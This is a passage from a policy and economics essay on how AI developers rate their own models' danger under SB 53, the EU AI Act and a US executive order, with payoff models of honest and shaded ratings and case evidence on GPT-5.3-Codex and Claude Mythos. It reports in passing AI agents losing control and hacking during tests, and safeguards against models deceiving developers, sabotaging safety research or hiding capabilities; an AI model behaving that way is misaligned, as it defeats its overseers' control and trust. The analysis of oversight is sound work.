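Vague thresholds also make a low rating easier for a company to defend. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The vaguer the threshold, the more ratings a company can reasonably claim to believe. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be liable for failing to comply with it.

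A company can be only so vague. Its framework must cover ten topics, and anyone can read it and complain. Employees who work on severe risks can report violations to the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation. A company may also want precise commitments to reassure customers or recruit researchers. So the laws need not reduce every framework to platitudes, but they do make each precise promise a little riskier than it was when a company that broke one faced only embarrassment. It would be hard to prove that a company had loosened a commitment because of this risk, since it could nearly always give a plausible technical reason.

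### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

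OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's High rating as precautionary. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the warning scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It completed 80% of the scenarios in a test that simulates attacks on a computer network, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks.

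OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could think any internal use of a High cyber model required the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in testing, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

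Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI's position is weaker because it published its clarification in the same document that announced the model.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for ambiguous frameworks, although it requires courts to interpret the act itself liberally in favour of its purposes. A developer can therefore benefit from having written an unclear promise, unless a court holds it to the stricter reading.

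OpenAI's claim about autonomy is weaker than its claim about the wording. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI thought the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI gave the higher rating for hacking because it could not rule that ability out, yet it treated the lack of positive evidence for autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. None of this shows that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI would have had trouble reaching its conclusion if it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking.

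The allegation has not led to a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case still shows how a cautious rating can create legal trouble, because OpenAI exposed itself to the allegation by giving a High rating that its evidence did not strictly require. If it had decided that the test results fell short of High, the Midas Project would have had to argue that the rating was wrong, which is much harder for an outsider than comparing a published tier with a published promise.

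### California's lawsuit took another route

California sued OpenAI nine months later over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of its agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These laws apply to all kinds of businesses and do not depend on a danger tier.

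The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This may be because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that do actual harm. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called in August for a stronger version, Fortune (2026) reported.

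California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

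A company's ratings could still matter in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. The complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), accuses OpenAI of deciding "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. A high self-rating is convenient evidence of such knowledge. A developer that rates its model as high-risk and then has an accident may therefore look more culpable than one that never tested, even if the first was more careful. The state could address this by arguing that a company should have known of the danger, which would also expose the developer that never tested to liability.

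An SB 53 case also remains possible. The California Attorney General's Office said it was continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with state law when it announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### The European Union: an outside test, then self-rating

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. A company therefore can't escape the duties attached to systemic risk by giving its model a low danger tier. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, since a small, efficient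 model may be quite capable, but it is much harder to skew than a judgement about hacking ability.

Once the duties apply, developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories commit to defining their own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and to justifying them. These tiers therefore affect how a company complies, but not whether the law covers it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a broken commitment could cost far more in Europe than in California.

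The AI Act gives companies more freedom over AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, which it normally treats as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot qualify for this exemption. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in a public database. A low self-rating removes most of the duties at once, which gives companies a much more direct incentive to under-classify than SB 53 does.

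Regulators can re-examine these decisions, and the Act provides for fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Proving that purpose is difficult because a deliberate misclassification and an honest mistake may produce the same paperwork. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems that providers themselves had exempted. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep it. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning under the Commission's plan, but a regulator could not have asked for the document until it learned that the system existed.

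### Executive Order 14409: the government sets the threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, and a company's own tier has no formal role in it.

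The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies as a covered model. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. This period therefore ends when the first partner gets access, which may be well before public release. Under the section's final clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

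If a government benchmark is secret, a company can't aim for a score just below the threshold, but outsiders also can't check whether officials apply the threshold evenly. A developer's own view of its model still matters at the start, because the developer decides whether to approach the government at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if the agencies wrote narrow criteria.

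The rules compared so far divide up the decision as follows:

| Rule | Who decides the tier | What follows | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | It must do what its framework promises for that tier | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | As in California, with a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
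| EU rules for general-purpose models | Compute and the Commission decide coverage; developers that follow the code define their own tiers | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 6(3) | The provider, subject to later review | Exemption from most high-risk duties | Fines for misclassifying to avoid the rules |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA | Voluntary early access for the government | None |

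### Was the limited release of GPT-5.6 licensing?

Within weeks, it came into question whether the order was really voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

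Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 five weeks before the order's benchmark and voluntary framework were due on 1 August. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The agreed procedure for such a request apparently did not exist when officials made it, so it is hard to see the restriction as an ordinary application of the order.

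Several commentators concluded that the US now had de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 news showed that Anthropic had not been a special case. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, uses the same label in its title.

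The legal case against that label is strong. The order disclaims licensing, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system without a statute and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. On this view, OpenAI could have refused the request it agreed to.

Both sides can be right, since one is describing the law and the other the likely consequences of saying no. But the arrangement may be less orderly than the term "licensing system" suggests. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, so a developer cannot work out beforehand what its model must do, or fail to do, to stay on the market.

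The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request and released its model without consequences. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise, since the export-control letter came after the company reportedly refused to pause the release of Fable 5. The jailbreak could also explain the letter, but OpenAI had seen all of this happen two weeks before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

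## Economic theory: when a company gains by rating too high or too low

A developer that expects officials to act on its rating has to consider what it stands to lose from each rating it could give. Economists have studied similar problems in central planning, product safety and law enforcement since the early 1980s. A simple payoff model with invented numbers helps show what their theories add.

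### The payoff model

Suppose a developer has tested an AI model and knows whether it meets a capability threshold. The developer can rate the model high or low. Four quantities determine which rating pays better:

- C is the cost of a high rating: safeguards, a slower release, lost sales and any restrictions the government adds.
- B is the benefit of a high rating.
- q is the chance that someone discovers a low rating was too low.
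- F is what the company then pays in fines, lawsuits and lost trust.

If the AI model really is dangerous, an honest high rating costs the company C − B. A false low rating costs it qF on average. Honesty is therefore at least as cheap as lying when

C − B ≤ qF.

If C is 100, B is 20 and F is 400, all in millions of dollars, the honest rating has a net cost of 80, so the company will be honest if the chance of discovery is at least 80/400, or 0.2. If the government then starts to respond to high ratings with a security designation that raises C to 300, the net cost rises to 280 and the chance of discovery has to be at least 0.7. Regulators who discovered half of all false low ratings would have kept the company honest before the change but not after it.

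The penalty matters as much as the chance of discovery. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If that were all the company could lose, the penalty for a single violation would not offset a net cost of $80 million even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so a chance of discovery of about 0.27 would be enough to offset the same cost. In the US states, most of F would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment.

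A company that only suspects danger has less reason to give its model a high rating. The cautious company in the earlier illustration thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has the dangerous ability. If officials can punish a low rating only when the model turns out to be dangerous, the expected penalty is 0.2 × q × 400, or 80q. A high rating with a net cost of 80 is then worthwhile only if discovery is certain, and after the designation it is never worthwhile. A designation would therefore discourage precautionary high ratings before it discouraged high ratings for models that clearly met the threshold. Officials could partly avoid this effect by punishing companies for ratings that contradict their own test results, whether or not the model later proves dangerous.

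### Rating a harmless model high

Now let B be 130 and C be 100. A high rating earns the company 30 whatever the AI model can do, so a company with a harmless model will rate it high unless the expected penalty for exaggeration exceeds 30. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 300. The chance may well be lower, because the company can usually reply that it could not rule out the danger.

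The benefit of a high rating can come from several places:

- Reputation. A high rating can make a company look careful to some people and technically impressive to others.
- Customers. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software may prefer the model with the most alarming cyber rating.
- Influence over rules. Legislators may turn for advice to the company that warned them first.
- Costs imposed on rivals. A warning may help to pass a mandate that hurts competitors more than it hurts the company.

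Together, the two cases give a condition for honest ratings in both directions. If E is the expected penalty for exaggeration, the company rates both dangerous and harmless models honestly when

−E ≤ C − B ≤ qF.

Above this range, the company rates everything low. Below it, the company rates everything high. Officials learn nothing from the rating in either case.

Security designations and mandates push companies towards opposite ends of the range. A designation applies to one company and raises its C. The export-control order of June 2026, for example, applied to Anthropic's models but not to comparable ones. A mandate, such as the compulsory audits in Senator Blumenthal's bill, would also apply to rivals, which could add to B. Officials therefore need to know who bears the consequences of a rating to predict how companies will shade it.

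### Claims that officials cannot check

So far the payoff model has treated the government's response as fixed. In practice, officials know that the company has a stake in its rating, and they can discount what it tells them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much information still gets through. In its model, a sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the receiver can't verify the message and sending it has no direct effect on either side's payoff. The sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in, and the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

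A standard textbook case shows how little detail a developer's rating can convey. Danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Officials want restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level. At most two messages are then credible: "low" for any danger below 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. Officials respond with the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Even if the developer published a scale with ten tiers, officials would learn no more than they would from two. If the gap between the two sides' preferred restrictions grew to 0.25, officials would learn nothing from the rating.

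*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes two extremes. If the sender and receiver of a message want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages are worthless. AI developers and governments fall between these extremes, since neither wants a catastrophe but the developer pays for many of the precautions. The theory also assumes that the receiver knows the direction of the sender's bias. Officials who don't know whether a company gains more by sounding safe or by sounding dangerous can't tell whether to adjust its rating up or down.

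Lying usually has a downside for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a downside that grows with the size of the lie, which could come from random audits, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. The sender in this model wants to appear higher on some scale than it is, and it almost always exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the receiver isn't fooled on average. But the sender can't simply stop exaggerating, because the receiver would mark down an honest message too.

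The same logic applies in reverse to a developer that wants to seem safer than it is. If officials assume that every company shades its rating down, they may treat an honest "High" as if it meant "Critical". An honest company would then lose more than the payoff model suggests. In Kartik's theory, reports move closer to the truth when senders have stronger reasons not to lie, but some senders at the favoured end of the scale always send the same messages as their neighbours. For AI ratings, that end would be the lowest risk tier, which would still include some models that are more dangerous than others.

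### Why silence can give a company away

Theory predicts much fuller disclosure when companies can keep quiet but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it contains and can be vague, but can't make a false statement. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers can infer that the box has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who makes no promise has an empty box. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, so the seller does best to tell them the exact number.

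Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result and used a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. If the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld information, it assumes the information is very unfavourable, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. On this reasoning, if a developer published its biology results but not its cyber results, officials would assume the cyber results were bad. The developer would gain nothing by hiding them, even without a law requiring publication.

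This result depends on claims being verifiable. Grossman gives the example of a diamond's weight, which any jeweller can check, and contrasts it with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A model's score on a fixed set of hacking tests can also be checked, but a judgement that the model can't attack "many hardened" systems is vaguer and harder to verify.

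Officials can infer a bad result from silence only if they also know that the company tested its model. Suppose 100 developers have one AI model each, and 20 of the models are dangerous. If every developer tests, the 80 with clean results publish them, and officials can conclude that the other 20 models are dangerous. If only half of the developers test, and dangerous models are equally common among those that test and those that don't, 40 publish clean results. The other 60 are silent: 50 did not test, including 10 with dangerous models, and 10 tested and hid a bad result. Officials can't tell these two groups apart, so a developer that hid a bad result appears to have only a 20 in 60, or one in three, chance of having a dangerous model.

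### Why a company might prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked what happens to testing when the law takes away the option of silence. In their theory, a firm can pay to learn how much harm, h, its product is likely to cause, and its profit π falls as customers expect more harm. If the firm must disclose whatever it finds, the information is worth

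E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm. This is its average profit when customers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume the average harm. If the firm may keep bad results to itself, information is worth more to it, so more firms test. Mandatory disclosure gets more out of the tests that firms run, but it leads them to run fewer. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society.

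The same thing can happen when officials punish false ratings but not skipped tests. Suppose the company in the earlier dangerous-model example, where C − B = 80 and F = 400, has not yet tested the model and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is dangerous. The tests cost 5 but are worth 15 to the company for other reasons, such as helping engineers fix faults. If the company skips the tests, it rates the model low, and officials can't punish it because it has not misstated anything it knew.

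| | Lax enforcement (q = 0.1) | Strict enforcement (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for a false low rating | 40 | 120 |
| What the company does after a bad result | Rates low, at an expected cost of 40 | Rates high, at a net cost of 80 |
| Expected cost of testing | 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 | 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 21 |
| Value of testing for other reasons | 15 | 15 |
| Does the company test? | Yes | No |

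Strict enforcement stops the company from lying, but also from testing, so nobody knows about the danger. Under lax enforcement, the company would at least have known, and officials would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding out.

An expected penalty of just over 6 for skipping the tests would solve the problem in this example, because it would cover the gap between 21 and 15. The company would then test, and strict enforcement would make it report the result honestly. The penalty can be small because it only has to make testing the better choice for the company. However, regulators would need to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists fire but not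 whether its smoke is toxic. A required list of AI tests would probably have similar gaps, and more would appear as AI systems gained new abilities.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modeled an agency that catches a firm hiding results only some of the time. Stricter enforcement reduced hiding but also reduced testing, including tests whose results the firm would have reported honestly. Firms tested less partly because they risked a fine if they hid results. Stricter enforcement also made not testing more attractive, because when inspectors look for hidden results and find none, the public becomes more optimistic about a firm that has published nothing. In some cases, a higher chance of detection left society worse off even when the extra monitoring was free.

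Liability for accidents could help, because a company that never tested its product can still be liable for the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell found that their trade-off disappears under strict liability, where the firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then stop caring about the risk because they expect to be compensated. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty toaster but fits AI catastrophes badly, since the harm could exceed everything the company owns and most victims would not be its customers.

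Companies left to themselves may also test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people more incentive to gather information than is good for society, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. A seller may pay for a test mainly to get a higher price, which shifts money from buyer to seller without improving the product. This worry seems less serious for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that learns of one early can add safeguards before release.

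A company can also delay its rating. If the net cost of 80 accrues evenly over the year a model is on sale, the company saves 20 for every three months it is still assessing the model. A penalty for false ratings would not apply, because the company's statement that testing continues would be true.

The company could also raise the threshold for "High" above the model's test scores, which would make its low rating accurate. California would only require it to publish a justification. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose their own tests and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that a social planner could improve the information and reduce wasted testing by raising the standard. The sellers in the paper want to pass, which for a developer seeking a low rating means staying under the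 threshold. A pass/fail threshold appeals to such a developer because a model just below it receives the same rating as one far below it.

In the payoff model, a crackdown on false ratings alone would encourage companies to avoid testing, wait or move the threshold. None of these responses involves a false statement, so none incurs the expected penalty qF. Raising q or F increases the expected penalty for lying but leaves the payoffs from the other three responses unchanged.

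### What the government does after an honest report

A high rating may also affect how the government treats the company's next model. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a familiar problem in planned economies, where officials used a factory's current output to set its future targets. Managers had to weigh this year's reward for doing well against the harder target they could expect next year.

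*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) examines planners who can't promise to leave a factory's targets alone. A productive factory pretends to be a weak one if what it gives up this year is worth less than the easier terms it will get next year. Planners can sometimes use bonuses to get factories to be honest, but in the cases the paper calls well behaved, the first-year bonus has to be larger than in a one-off deal. A promise not to use the information would help, but planners can change their minds, their successors may not feel bound, and new information may give them a good reason to break the promise.

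Developers face a similar problem if officials use one honest high rating to justify tougher treatment of the next model. Suppose the company expects to lose another 100 as a result. C rises from 100 to 200, and the chance of discovery needed to keep the company honest rises from 0.2 to 0.45. This happens even though the present government has imposed no new restriction, because the company expects one. Anthropic has some reason to expect one, because the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the export controls.

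Competition may weaken the ratchet effect. In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) observed substantial ratchet effects that nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. Workers can leave an employer who punishes good work, but an AI developer can't easily move to another government, so the result might not carry over. Competition for customers could still give developers a reason to show what their models can do, even if officials are watching.

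Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, offer officials a more hopeful way to use honest reports. When people report their own harmful acts, enforcers save the cost of catching them, and those who report face a certain sanction rather than an uncertain one. A company will accept this bargain only if the certain cost of reporting is no greater than the expected cost of concealment. With q at 0.2 and F at 400, the expected cost of concealment is 80, so officials can impose a net cost of up to 80 on a developer that reports a dangerous model. If they impose 280, as with the security designation, the developer has no incentive to report.

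The analogy with Kaplow and Shavell's offenders is limited. Those offenders know what they did, but a developer that hasn't tested its model may have nothing to report. A developer with a dangerous model also hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Officials may need to restrict the model because it is dangerous, even if its developer has been honest. They could still preserve some incentive to report by treating a developer that concealed the danger much more harshly than one that reported it.

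### Gaining from rules that cost rivals more

A company may want stricter rules, even ones it has to obey, because they can raise its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if the rivals survive, and the firm doesn't have to lose money first. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard that costs the firm behind it almost nothing but shuts its competitors out of the market.

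The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals' cost, and the market price rises by $2. The dominant firm earns an extra $1 on every unit it continues to sell. How far the price rises depends on how readily customers would leave. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the price can't rise and the firm gains nothing. Developers whose customers could switch to foreign models not covered by the rule would therefore gain less from the strategy.

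Audits and safety frameworks are largely fixed costs, which do not grow with sales. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the traditional theory, which focused on variable costs, to fixed ones. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 1% for a company with $500 million. But California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a law of this kind puts most pressure on mid-sized developers and largely spares start-ups.

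This motive can produce a false high rating only if the rating influences the law. Suppose a mandate would be worth 1,000 to the leading developer. If a high rating made the mandate 11 percentage points more likely to pass, it would add 110 to B, raising it from 20 to 130, which is enough to make exaggeration profitable in the earlier example. An increase of one percentage point would add only 10. The government documents of 2026 suggest that the smaller effect may be more realistic for formal tiers, since officials mostly cited looser warnings or used the tier as background. Other developers with low compliance costs would also benefit from the mandate without bearing the costs of the high rating, so each has some reason to leave the high rating to another company.

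### Where the theories disagree

Sobel and Crawford's theory implies that officials learn little from self-interested ratings, whereas Grossman's and Milgrom's imply that companies end up revealing everything. Kartik showed that these are two ends of one scale. When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict sharply, the receiver learns everything if lying is impossible and nothing if lying carries no penalty. Where a company's rating falls on this scale depends on whether an outsider can repeat the company's tests and get the same answer, which probably varies by domain. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Mythos, but nobody can quickly repeat a judgement about whether AI has doubled the pace of research. If repeatability does vary in this way, officials should trust cyber ratings more than ratings for automated research, even from the same company.

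The ratchet effect predicts that a company will rate its risk too low if it fears tougher targets for itself, while the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that it will rate its risk too high if it hopes to burden its competitors. Both assume that the company expects its rating to influence future rules. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing how ratings changed after a government restricted a single developer with how they changed after an industry-wide mandate. Comparing companies would be harder, because the developer with the most capable model has the most to fear from a ratchet but may also be the one that can best afford to comply with a mandate.

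The theories also differ on whether tougher penalties help. In the basic payoff model and in Kartik's theory, tougher penalties for lying make ratings more honest. In the work of Dahm and colleagues, they can leave officials with less information, because companies stop testing. The effect depends largely on whether a developer can avoid learning what its model can do. This is difficult with hacking, because the developer measures coding ability anyway to sell the product, and the two skills overlap. It is easier with biological weapons, where a good laboratory trial is slow and has little commercial use. Tough penalties for false ratings may therefore work reasonably well for hacking but backfire for biological weapons, unless the law also requires the biological tests.

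Researchers who counted only false ratings would miss this effect, because a company that stopped testing would look more honest. They would also need to know how many tests each company ran, when it ran them and how much it spent. Manipulation could also show up in test scores. An unusual number should fall just below the threshold if companies manipulate results to avoid a higher tier, and just above it if they exaggerate risk. But each company rates only a few models a year and often changes its tests, so it may take a long time to collect enough comparable scores to see such a pattern.

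## Case evidence from AI developers: signs of ratings set too high or too low

AI developers have published too few comparable ratings to test these theories statistically. Individual cases can still show whether a company's claims went beyond its evidence and what the company stood to gain.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger of Mythos?

Critics have treated Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview as a test of whether the company overstates danger, although the warning was not a formal tier. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people. He compared Anthropic's approach to building a bomb and selling shelters for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also granted that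 some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

Altman was wrong about who paid whom. Anthropic gave its partners $100 million in usage credits for Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. But free credits can also be good marketing, since a bank that builds its security work around Mythos may later pay to keep using it.

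David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own benefit. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported in October 2025 that Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks identified a plausible motive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. But he was talking about state laws, six months before the warning, so his charge isn't evidence about what Mythos could do.

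Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence on whether risk ratings are set too high or too low. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. They asked each model to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In a separate test on open-source programs, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos also found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

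Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, and promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the file in April. This makes lying about those flaws risky, although Anthropic chose which flaws to publish hashes for.

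The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos separately from Anthropic. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but a newer version passed it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished the corporate one in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

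Anthropic's estimate of its own lead was much less accurate. The company had expected another developer to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's corporate simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success means almost nothing. Anthropic may have misjudged its lead because it could not see its rivals' unreleased models, but a long lead also makes a company look impressive.

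Sceptics questioned whether Mythos was much of an advance. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, the score had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited experiments in which small, cheap models found some of the same flaws as Mythos.

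The small-model experiments are weaker evidence than they sound. A reader's comment below Newport's article quotes AISLE, the company that ran one of them, as saying that it gave the models the faulty function directly, often with hints, which makes a flaw much easier to find. AISLE replied that a well-designed system would narrow the search this way by itself, but it did not test that step in the experiment.

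The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a heavily audited code library. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, weighed this result against the rest of the public evidence. It separated two abilities that Anthropic's warning had combined:

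- **Writing exploits.** Epoch AI pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.
- **Finding flaws.** The evidence was unclear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

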